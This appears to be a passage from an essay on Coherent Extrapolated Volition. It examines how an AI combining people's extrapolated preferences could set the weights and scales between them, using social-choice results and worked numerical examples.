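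Some predictions of what a person would want deserve more trust than others. Yudkowsky calls it "spread" when the AI can't tell which of several things the person would want, and "muddle" when the person's wishes contradict each other, as when they would complain whether or not they got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

### Acting only on agreement

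The AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and few people strongly object, a condition Yudkowsky calls coherence. In Arbital's examples, nearly everyone would want the AI to stop other machines from turning people into paperclips, so it should do that. People would not agree on the best pizza topping, so the AI should leave toppings alone. Yudkowsky requires less agreement for preventing something than for steering humanity towards one particular future. If people's extrapolated wishes don't agree on anything, the AI should stop rather than force an answer.

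If agreement meant unanimity, the AI would need no weights. It could tell Ann and Ben to avoid E, because both prefer C, but it could not choose between A, B and C. It also couldn't leave them alone, as it could with the pizza, because they have to share one option. Arbital considers a similar case, in which two people want juice and the helper can bring only one kind. If no kind suits both, it advises finding one that one person likes and the other feels lukewarm about, and tossing a coin or something similar to decide who gets the one they like. This still requires some idea of how much each person cares.

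Yudkowsky does not require unanimity. He writes that a slight, muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent. Comparing the two requires weights, although he does not mention any. If we compare totals, the smaller group wins only if its members care more than six times as much on average. Suppose everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, and out of every hundred people, 60 would gain 0.1 each and 10 would lose 0.7 each. The losses add up to 7 and the gains to 6, so the minority prevails. Halving the minority's scale changes nobody's preferences, but it reduces their total losses to 3.5, so the majority prevails.

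Yudkowsky's measure of strength is "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy", but these can conflict. A calm person may have thought through their view more carefully than a furious one. Extrapolation also changes people's emotions. If people wish they were calmer, their extrapolated selves will feel less strongly, so a measure based on emotion will give them less weight than people who are content with their tempers.

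Arbital relies on a similar comparison to reassure people who want to protect animals. Most of humanity would gain little from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. The page refers to Bostrom and Ord's parliament, where a group can use most of its limited influence on one issue. This approach avoids measuring emotions, but giving each person equal influence also fixes the weights.

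### Who counts

Yudkowsky wants to avoid giving anyone a reason to fight over the AI's starting rule, and he argues that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. If Dennis thinks it would be fair for him to own the world, Yudkowsky would ask Dennis, and everyone else, to recommend a general policy without mentioning their own names, so nobody would have a reason to recommend Dennis. Yudkowsky applies the same test to himself by asking what advice he would give to terrorists who were building such an AI and feared getting it wrong. He would want them to include all of humanity, so he concludes that he should too.

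Arbital's case for counting every living person equally is that doing so is a Schelling point, a solution that stands out enough for people to settle on it without negotiating. For example, Alice can't easily persuade Carol that the AI should follow Alice's extrapolated wishes and ignore Bob's. The page leaves out animals and the dead because the AI will find out if people would, on reflection, want to include them, and because neither group can protest or withdraw its support in the meantime. Infants and isolated tribes can't do much about being left out either, but they count because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, and because ignoring them seems unkind.

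A commenter on the page replies that several other rules have just as good a claim to stand out:

- equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate
- weight in proportion to a person's present influence
- equal weight for everyone who has ever lived
- weight for the people who would have lived in future generations.

The commenter adds that if the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break away. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, and they could obstruct the project. This is again the problem of choosing a disagreement point. Equal counting may still be morally right, but it doesn't follow from Yudkowsky's hope of leaving nobody with a reason to fight.

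The choice changes the result for Ann and Ben. If both their scales run from 0 to 1 and have equal weight, A wins. If three future children with Ben's tastes also count, Ann's share of the weight falls to 20 percent and B wins.

Arbital departs from equal weights in one place. Most people might be selfish even after extrapolation, and might approve of a world where they can own artificial beings as slaves. As a safeguard, the AI would also extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, and let them accept or reject the plan derived from everyone's wishes. They could not rewrite the plan in detail, but people who contributed nothing would have no say in this second decision.

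### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to increase agreement, because many disputes come from factual errors, poor reasoning or impulses that people wish they didn't have. He also expects goodwill to survive better than hatred, because the wishes of two groups that hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of people who care about everybody add up.

Learning more can also destroy agreement. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor, traditional country that could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and ideas to end the traditional way of life. The rest want it because they expect a little more convenience and no threat to that way of life. The two groups can't both be right about what the bridge will do. Mongin calls their agreement spurious unanimity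 and argues that it gives an outside observer no reason to favour the bridge.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give an example with numbers. Two gentlemen have agreed to a duel, but either can still back out. Each has a utility of 1 for winning, 0 for no duel and −5 for losing, which means death. If each is 85 percent sure that he will win, each expects

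0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10,

so both prefer to fight. The Pareto condition then requires the group to prefer the duel too. But if they agreed on the first man's chance of winning, he would want to fight only if it was above 5/6, and his opponent only if it was below 1/6. No shared belief could make both of them want the duel.

Harsanyi's theorem avoids such cases because everyone in it faces gambles with the same known probabilities. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995), people may have different beliefs, but each person's choices, and the group's, satisfy Leonard Savage's conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. Anyone who meets these conditions acts as if they had one probability for each event and one utility function. Mongin shows that if the group also respects unanimous strict preferences, it has to adopt either one person's beliefs or one person's utility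 function, which is a form of dictatorship. Under the strong Pareto condition, no solution exists. These results need some technical assumptions, in particular that people differ in both beliefs and tastes.

Ann and Ben can show where the conflict comes from. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 90 percent chance of rain tomorrow and Ben thinks there is a 10 percent chance, and the group can choose one option for rain and another for dry weather. As in Harsanyi's theorem, respecting unanimity leads to a weighted sum of their expected utilities. With equal weights, the sum is

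0.9·u(Ann, rain) + 0.1·u(Ann, dry) + 0.1·u(Ben, rain) + 0.9·u(Ben, dry),

where u(Ann, rain) is Ann's utility for whatever the group does if it rains. Ann's utility counts nine times as much as Ben's in the choice for rain, and a ninth as much in the choice for dry weather. The group therefore prefers A to B if it rains and B to A if it doesn't, although neither Ann nor Ben cares about the weather. No single utility function for the five options can produce both rankings.

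Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* shows that the conflict disappears if the group's utility for an option may depend on the weather in this way. But the group's choices then no longer reveal any definite belief about how likely rain is.

### Weights that follow people's forecasts

Ann and Ben may be happy with weights that depend on the weather. If the group chooses A for rain and B for dry weather, Ann expects a utility of 0.92 and Ben expects 0.93. Both prefer this plan to C, which gives each of them 0.63. In effect, they are betting control over the decision on the weather.

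Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that this holds in general for a machine that serves people with different beliefs. A policy is efficient if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another. To be efficient, the machine must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and it must keep changing the weights:

present weight = starting weight × probability the person gave to what the machine has observed.

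In Critch's example, a robot is about to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Half a cake is worth 20 to each of them and a whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90 percent sure that the tint will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 27, but no fixed weights can produce this policy.

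The shift grows over time. Suppose Ann gives each day a 60 percent chance of rain and Ben gives it 40 percent. If it rains on seven of the next ten days, Ann's weight grows to about five times Ben's. Her better forecasts give her more say over everything else the machine decides.

*Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a follow-up to Critch's paper, points out that such a contract works only if people still honour it after losing their bets. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, question whether the bets are improvements at all. They see nothing suspicious in a trade between people who like different things, because tastes can't be wrong. But when a trade depends on incompatible beliefs, at least one person may be mistaken. They would count an option as better for everyone only if some shared belief would also make everyone prefer it. Ann and Ben's plan fails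 this test because Ann would prefer it to C only if the chance of rain was above about 53.8 percent, and Ben only if it was below about 52.9 percent.

Critch's theorem also leaves the starting weights open. As Critch notes, a machine that serves one person and ignores the other is efficient too.

### What shared information settles

Gilboa and colleagues, in the paper with the duel, recommend applying the Pareto condition only to gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The group can then have a single belief and a single utility function, each a weighted combination of the individual ones. The two sets of weights are chosen separately, so a good forecaster can have more weight in the group's beliefs without having more in its utility function. The theorem doesn't determine either set, but *Bayesian social aggregation* mentions a later version by Brandl that uses relative utilitarianism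 to fix the utility weights.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) also describes an objection to the restricted condition: people may agree on a probability only because each lacks information that the others have. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball, with replacement, from an urn in which, say, 10 percent of the balls are white. Neither sees the other's ball, and each estimates the chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even. If both drew white, each estimates 10 percent, the chance that the other also drew white. Any average of their beliefs is also 10 percent. But an observer who hears both estimates can work out that both balls are white, so the total is certain to be even.

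If the two people told each other what they had drawn, they would both reach the right answer. Extrapolation is supposed to give everybody the same information in this way, which removes many of the problems that come from different beliefs. Neither duellist would overrate his chances, and the people deciding about the bridge would all expect the same effects. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their updated probabilities are common knowledge between them, then those updated probabilities must be equal. Critch shows that when people have the same beliefs, the weights stop shifting and the result is again Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

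The argument depends heavily on the assumption that people start from the same probabilities. Suppose Ann initially gives a hypothesis a 90 percent chance and Ben gives it 10 percent. Both then learn something that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Ann's probability rises to about 99 percent and Ben's to about 53 percent. With enough evidence their probabilities would end up close together, but on some questions, such as the effects of a decision centuries from now, even a very capable AI may not have enough.

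*Preference Aggregation With Incomplete Information* applies the Pareto condition only when it is common knowledge that everyone prefers an option. Even this weaker condition, together with a monotonicity condition, implies that people must share their starting probabilities. Letting people have a range of probabilities instead of exact ones does not remove the conflict either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that a version of the Pareto condition can be incompatible with respecting everyone's tastes even if everyone has the same range.

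The AI could use its own probabilities for everyone. Arbital's version of CEV comes close to this, because it imagines people knowing everything the AI knows. The group would then have one set of beliefs, but on questions with little evidence, the result could depend on the probabilities the AI started from.

### More than one extrapolated self

A person's own preferences may also be inconsistent. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits these preferences. To help this person, the page suggests letting them choose from all three toppings at once, finding out which they would enjoy most, or asking what they would want after learning that their preferences go in a circle. These methods may lead to different toppings.

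The order of the steps can also matter. Suppose Ben wishes he were less fearful and doesn't yet know that D involves a danger. If he becomes calmer before he learns of the danger, it may not trouble him much, and he may like D as much as A. If he learns of the danger first, he may decide his fear is useful and keep it, so D stays at the bottom of his scale. With equal ranges, the group chooses B in the first case and A in the second.

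Yudkowsky was aware of this problem and would let the AI try a second order of steps if the first produced no agreement, but not search through many orders for a result that somebody liked. This does not help if both orders produce agreement, but on different things. The AI could instead average the utility functions of the two versions of Ben, but it would then need to put them on a common scale. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* makes this point about a single agent unsure which of two utility functions is its own. So extrapolating even one person's preferences can require choosing weights.

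In *Preferences*, a thesis outline, Vallinder treats extrapolating preferences and combining them as separate problems. Extrapolation methods differ in how consistent their results are, so Vallinder asks whether any single way of combining preferences would work with all of these methods.

Others doubt that reflection would make people agree much. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) denies that people's different moralities rest on a shared human core. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing has one coherent endpoint, and aims to help people pursue many different goals. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation first, and would permit an AI to deceive people if their idealized selves approved. It proposes fixed requirements of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness,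 and allows different values beyond them. Such requirements could rule out some options for everyone, but would not determine how to choose among the rest. Arbital also considers CEV too difficult a goal for the first very capable AI, partly because phrases like "know more" are hard to define.

### Why the scale stays open

Suppose extrapolation overcomes all these difficulties. Ann and Ben know every relevant fact, agree on all probabilities, and each have one set of preferences that satisfies the VNM axioms. They may still want different things, and we can still multiply either person's utility function by any positive number without changing that person's choices. Learning more may change which gambles someone accepts, but it doesn't single out one scale as correct.

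The table of Ann's and Ben's utilities could therefore already describe their extrapolated preferences. The earlier results would all still hold, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on whether Ann and Ben are well informed. Any of A, B and C could still win, depending on the normalization.

Giving Ann perfect information would not by itself settle how to weigh her preferences against Ben's. If there is a fact about how strongly Ben feels, she would presumably know it. She might then care more about what happens to him, or conclude that his gains should count for more than hers. Caring more about him would change her preferences, but we could still rescale her new utility function without changing the preferences it represents. Her conclusion would be an opinion about the weights. An AI would need a rule for using that opinion, and Ben might disagree with her.

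Extrapolation can still make the choice of weights less important. Suppose Ben has misjudged A, and his utility for it rises from 0.3 to 0.7 once he knows more. Ann and Ben now both prefer A to C, so B is A's only rival. A wins if Ann has more than about 27 percent of the weight, down from about 47 percent before. But if new information instead lowered Ben's utility for A to 0.1, C would win when Ann had between about 46 and 59 percent of the weight, and A or B could win at other weights.

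## Whether extrapolated people could choose the weights themselves

Extrapolation doesn't settle the scales of Ann's and Ben's utility functions, but it might give both of them well-considered views about how much each should count. The AI could ask for those views and use them to set the weights. Yudkowsky had something like this in mind. He describes CEV as a way of asking people what solution they want, not as the solution itself. He would let their extrapolated wishes replace the rule for combining wishes, along with anything else in the AI's design.

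The difficulty with letting extrapolated people choose the weights is a regress. If Ann thinks her share of the total weight should be 55 percent and Ben thinks hers should be 40 percent, the AI needs another set of weights to combine their opinions. It could ask them how much each opinion should count, but they may disagree about that too.

Letting one person choose the rule would end the regress. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg considers giving this choice to an extrapolated version of one person, Tim. But a group has no will for Tim to discover until somebody picks a rule for combining its members' wishes. Many rules would be valid choices, including the parliament in which a few fanatics can take nearly everything. Steve, who had no part in the choice, therefore has no reason to expect a rule that is good for him, however clever Tim becomes.

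### A starting rule that people can replace

Yudkowsky accepts that the AI needs some rule before it can ask people anything: "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." But the programmers only need a first rule that is good enough for the AI to work out what better rule people would want. The AI can then adopt the better rule, ask again, and continue until it reaches a rule that people would keep.

Yudkowsky gives a similar answer to a reader who wondered whether the wisest people should count for more. He says we can ask what people would call wisdom if they knew more, then ask the wiser people they would become by that standard, and so on. This avoids the circularity of defining wisdom as whatever wiser people would call wisdom. He strongly dislikes weighting people by wisdom, and notes that it would first require a majority of extrapolated wishes on how to judge wisdom.

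Different starting rules may lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. Yudkowsky would let the AI check whether one end point clearly stands out. If several are good enough, he doesn't mind which one humanity reaches. Ann and Ben would mind, because one end point might select A and another B.

How easily people can replace a rule depends on the rule. Yudkowsky first proposed that the AI act only on strong agreement, then noticed that this would make the starting rule very hard to change. It is "almost impossible to get rid of compromise", he writes, if people have to compromise on how to do it. He therefore wanted a large enough majority to be able to rewrite the rule completely. For a similar reason, he opposed starting with a rule that gives each person their own wish. A group can give individuals that power but cannot take it back afterwards, so any mistake the programmers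 made in separating one person's wishes from another's would be permanent.

Yudkowsky considers it a real possibility that, if a majority could easily rewrite the rule, 80 percent of people would change it to exclude the other 20 percent. He still refuses to build in a list of rights, because the programmers would then be deciding for humanity. At most, he would allow a judge who can switch the AI off. The first set of weights can therefore have lasting effects even if everyone expects to replace it.

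### Averaging the weights people give one another

Another approach tries to do without common starting weights. The statistician Morris DeGroot analysed it in 1974, and Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner developed it into a theory of rational agreement. They mostly had factual questions in mind, such as how much a firm will sell next year. Each person gives everybody, including themselves, a weight that reflects how much they trust that person's judgment. Everyone then replaces their estimate with their own weighted average of all the estimates, and repeats this until they agree.

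People can use the same procedure to decide on the weights themselves. Suppose Ann and Ben are joined by Dennis, the would-be owner of the world. They propose the following shares:

| | Ann's share | Ben's share | Dennis's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's proposal | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben's proposal | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Dennis's proposal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ann averages the three proposals, using the weights in her own proposal. Her new figure for Dennis's share is

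0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.425.

Ben does the same with his own weights, so nobody has to choose common weights first. Dennis gives the others no weight and never changes his proposal. The next table shows how Ann's and Ben's proposals change. Each lists the shares of Ann, Ben and Dennis in that order.

| Rounds of averaging | Ann's proposal | Ben's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 20%, 60%, 20% |
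| 1 | 30%, 27.5%, 42.5% | 22%, 41%, 37% |
| 3 | 15%, 20%, 65% | 16%, 23%, 62% |
| 7 | 5%, 7%, 87% | 6%, 8%, 86% |
| 15 | 0.7%, 1.0%, 98.3% | 0.8%, 1.1%, 98.1% |

Dennis ends up with all the weight, because in each round some of Ann's and Ben's weight moves to him and he gives none back. Even if he conceded 1 percent to each of them, he would finish with about 92 percent. If Ben also claimed all the weight for himself, the three would never agree, because Ann would come to favour an equal split between Ben and Dennis while each of them still claimed all of it.

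Lehrer argued that refusing to average is dogmatic, because it in effect gives everyone else's opinion a weight of zero. But Ann can take Dennis's opinion into account once without averaging it into hers again in every later round. Respect for other people's opinions also doesn't tell her which kind of average to use. A weighted geometric average multiplies the proposals instead of adding them, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. Dennis's proposal of zero for everyone else would then give him all the weight after one round.

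The procedure also treats confidence in one's own judgment and a claim to more influence as the same thing. People who give themselves a high weight when estimating sales are expressing confidence. If they are dividing influence, they are also claiming a larger share, and the procedure gives more influence to those who insist on it most stubbornly.

Averaging only once limits this reward. Heyd and Segal (2002), in *Democratically Elected Aristocracies*, propose a vote in two stages. People first say how much weight different groups should have on a particular issue. For example, some may want women to count for more than men on abortion. Everyone then votes on the issue itself, with the weights from the first stage. Heyd and Segal prove that, with more than three groups, each group's weight must be the plain average of the weights people would give it, provided that two conditions hold:

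- The result depends on how many people propose each weight for a group, but not on who they are.
- If everyone multiplies the weight they would give a group by the same factor, the group's final weight changes by that factor.

The first condition makes everyone's opinion count equally in the first stage, so the theorem assumes equal weights at that stage and doesn't derive them. Heyd and Segal accept this limit, and write that voting cannot settle all the conditions of its own use. A plain average of the three proposals above would give Ann 23 percent of the weight, Ben 28 percent and Dennis 48 percent.

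Counting everyone's opinion about weights equally still leaves more than one way to combine those opinions. In an example from Heyd and Segal, a fifth of the population supports a measure and the rest oppose it. Forty percent of people think only the supporters should count, and would give each of them a weight of 5. The other 60 percent would give each supporter a weight of 2.4 and each opponent 0.65. Averaging these opinions gives each supporter 3.44 and each opponent 0.39, so the measure passes with 69 percent of the total weight. But if each person instead votes for the outcome that their own preferred weights would produce, the measure fails by 60 percent to 40, because the supporters narrowly lose under the weights the 60 percent prefer.

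The weights people consider right on one issue may also depend on the weights used for another. Someone may want women to have more say on one issue because they had too little on another. Heyd and Segal show that, if these opinions vary smoothly, at least one set of weights is consistent across all the issues, though there may be many. For example, if everyone wants women to have the same weight on two issues, any common weight is consistent.

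### Leaving out what people claim for themselves

Dennis benefits from the plain average because his own proposal helps set his share. Yudkowsky's rule, which deletes a person's name from any advice they give, would prevent this. If we delete what each person claims for themselves and rescale the rest, Ann divides the weight equally between Ben and Dennis, and Ben divides it equally between Ann and Dennis. Dennis gave the other two nothing, so we can treat him as neutral between them. Each of the three then gets one third.

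Economists have studied this idea as a way of dividing money, for instance among partners who disagree about who earned the profit. de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), in *Impartial division of a dollar*, let each person report only how much the others deserve relative to one another. They impose two conditions:

- Impartiality: a person's report has no effect on their own share.
- Consensus: if some division fits everybody's reports, the rule selects it.

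Averaging the reports is impartial but fails the second condition. Suppose Ann, Ben and Dennis all agree that Ann deserves half and the other two a quarter each. Ben and Dennis each leave out their own share and report that Ann should get two thirds of the rest. Ann can't vote for herself, so the average over three reports gives her only 4/9.

For three people, exactly one rule meets both conditions. Ann's share is 1/(1 + x + y), where x is Ben's share divided by Ann's according to Dennis, and y is Dennis's share divided by Ann's according to Ben. Ben's and Dennis's shares work the same way. In the example, x and y are both one half, so Ann gets half, as she should.

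When the reports conflict, this rule does not pay out the whole dollar. Suppose Ann reports that Ben deserves twice as much as Dennis, Ben reports that Dennis deserves twice as much as Ann, and Dennis reports that Ann deserves twice as much as Ben. Each gets 2/7 of the dollar, and 1/7 is left over. The group could throw away leftover money, but only the ratios between weights matter, so using these shares as weights has the same effect as scaling them up to add to 1. The rule is then no longer impartial, because Ann can raise her scaled share from 33 to 46 percent by instead reporting that Ben deserves everything and Dennis nothing.

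Groups of four or more can avoid the waste. De Clippel and colleagues split the dollar into as many equal parts as there are people and assign one part to each person. The others receive shares of that part according to a rule that ignores the assigned person's opinion, and the assigned person gets whatever is left. This always pays out the full dollar and satisfies both conditions. But many such rules exist, and they differ, for example, in whether they combine conflicting reports by median or geometric mean, so people could still disagree about which to use.

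An impartial rule stops people from raising their own shares, but they can still raise each other's. Suppose Ann and Ben each report that the other deserves everything and Dennis nothing. If Dennis is neutral between them, the three-person rule gives Ann and Ben half each and Dennis nothing. They could leave someone with nothing even if that person had asked only for an equal share. With more people, de Clippel and colleagues can design a rule that gives someone nothing only if everyone else agrees, but a hostile group could still reduce a person's share to almost nothing.

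A further problem is that people have a reason to misreport when the shares are weights in a common decision. Someone who cares only about their own share of a dollar has no reason to misreport what others deserve, but Ann gains whenever anyone with her tastes gains influence. Imagine two people with Ben's preferences and two with Ann's. If each divides the weight equally among the other three, and we average their reports, each side gets half the weight and A wins. If the two who favour B instead assign all the weight to each other, their side gets five sixths and B wins.

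### Rules that choose themselves

A rule might justify itself if people who used it to choose among rules would choose that same rule. To test this, suppose Ann and Ben judge each rule only by the option it selects. With all five options available, equalizing ranges selects A, equalizing variances selects B, and equalizing ranges over only the undominated options selects C. Ann and Ben therefore each assign the first rule the same utility as A, the second the same as B, and the third the same as C.

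We can now apply each rule to a list of rules, setting people's scales from the options to which the listed rules lead.

| Rules on the list | Equal ranges choose | Equal variances choose | Ranges over undominated options choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| These three | Undominated ranges | Undominated ranges | Undominated ranges |
| These three and one that leads to D | Equal ranges | Equal ranges | Undominated ranges |
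| These three and one that leads to E | Equal variances | Equal variances | Undominated ranges |

In the first row, all three starting rules lead to the same rule and to option C. In the second, two rules choose themselves, so the group ends up with A or C depending on which rule it starts with. In the third, it ends up with B or C. Adding a rule that none of the three would choose can change the possible end points, just as dominated options could change the winner under relative utilitarianism. Taking ranges over undominated options looks more robust here, but it does not always choose itself outright, because it ties with equal ranges when those are the only two rules on the list.

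Semih Koray proved a general result of this kind in 2000, for rules that use only people's rankings of at least three options. If a rule treats all options alike, respects unanimous preferences and chooses itself from every list of rules, it is a dictatorship. For example, the rule that Dennis decides everything chooses itself because Dennis can never do better under another rule. The fact that a rule chooses itself is therefore no evidence that it is fair.

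Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson proposed a weaker requirement in 2004. They studied votes on whether to change the status quo, where a rule sets the number of votes needed for a change. They call a rule self-stable if no other rule could win enough votes to replace it under the existing one. Some groups have no self-stable rule. Suppose five people's favourite thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4 votes, and each person likes a threshold less the further it is from their favourite. If the threshold is 3, three people vote to lower it to 2. If it is 2, the other two have enough votes to raise it back to 3. The remaining thresholds are not self-stable either, because all five people would vote to lower a threshold of 5, four would vote to lower a threshold of 4, and any one person could raise a threshold of 1.

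The group can escape this cycle with a separate rule for amendments. If every amendment requires unanimity, a threshold of 3 is stable, because the person who likes it best will never agree to change it. But a threshold of 2 or 4 is also stable, so the group keeps whichever of these it starts with, which is the kind of inertia that worried Yudkowsky.

### What Ann thinks is fair and what she stands to gain

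If people judge weights only by what they get from them, choosing the weights repeats the original dispute. Ann favours any weights that make A win, and Ben favours any that make B win. Asking extrapolated people about weights can help settle the dispute only if they also have views about which weights would be fair, regardless of who benefits.

*Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) distinguishes moral preferences, which have to be impartial, from the preferences that determine someone's well-being, which should be self-interested. An AI that could predict people's answers could test which kind it had found. Suppose Ann supports the equal-ranges rule. If she and Ben swapped utilities, the rule would still select A, which would then be worth only 0.3 to her. If she would then drop the rule, her support for it was probably self-interested. Many participants in the tree-harvesting experiments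 changed their principle once a new position gave them a selfish reason to.

Keeping people ignorant of the results might also help. Arbital compares CEV to a way of settling a disagreement between two scientists about the mass of the electron. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, but both might let the AI work out the mass from evidence. Arbital adds that such agreement is easier before the AI has produced an answer. This may help the present Ann and Ben agree on a procedure, but their extrapolated selves would know everything the AI knows, including which option each rule selects. The AI could hide this from them, but that would put them behind a veil of ignorance and bring back the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls.

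Sincere moral views can also conflict. Adler examines theories on which moral facts consist in what a group of idealized advisers would prefer. If all the advisers necessarily rank the options the same way, there is nothing to combine. Adler shows that if they could have any combination of rankings, conditions much like Arrow's leave only a unanimity rule, under which one option is at least as good as another only if every adviser thinks so. Limiting how far the advisers can disagree makes other rules possible, such as majority voting, but two further conditions again leave only the unanimity rule.

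Unanimity settles little about the weights. In the earlier example, Ann thinks her fair share is 55 percent and Ben thinks it is 40 percent. If both are sincere and each considers a share less fair the further it is from their own figure, they agree that 40 percent is better than 30 and that 55 is better than 70. But they disagree about every pair of shares between 40 and 55 percent, and within that range any of A, B and C can win, depending on the share chosen.

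Heyd and Segal's two-stage method would at least keep moral views separate from interests, because people assign weights in one vote and express their preferences in another. But Heyd and Segal limit their method to issues such as abortion rights, and exclude questions of how to divide a cake and who is a member of society. People setting CEV's weights would be deciding how to divide influence over the future, and whether animals or future generations should have any.

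### When asking would succeed

If everyone agreed on the weights, the regress would end. Any starting rule that respects unanimous views would then give the same answer, however much each person's opinion counted. But people would have to agree on the scales as well as the weights. If Ann and Ben both want everyone to have equal weight, but Ann would scale utilities to have equal ranges and Ben would scale them to have equal variances, they still disagree about whether to choose A or B.

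Even without unanimity, every reasonable starting rule might lead to the same final rule, as all three did in the first row of the table. But somebody would have to decide which starting rules are reasonable. That takes at least one moral judgment before anyone answers, because the list has to exclude dictatorships, which never lead to any other rule. Requiring anonymity, which most people would probably accept as a minimum, isn't enough, because all three rules in the table satisfy it and they don't lead to the same result in the other two rows.

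The disagreement also might not matter. In the earlier example where new information makes Ben like A better, he and Ann can disagree about her fair share without affecting the choice, as long as both put it at 30 percent or more. But with the original table, even a small disagreement can change the winner. An AI could check whether the disagreement matters by finding the winner under every proposed weighting, without deciding which proposal is right. Dennis can spoil this check by proposing that only he should count, unless the AI may ignore such proposals.

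If asking fails in all these ways, the AI can keep the weights it started with or stop, as Yudkowsky recommends when people's wishes don't cohere. Stopping isn't neutral between Ann and Ben, because they then get whatever happens without the AI. If that is E, Ben gets a utility of 0.5 and Ann gets her worst outcome, although both prefer C.
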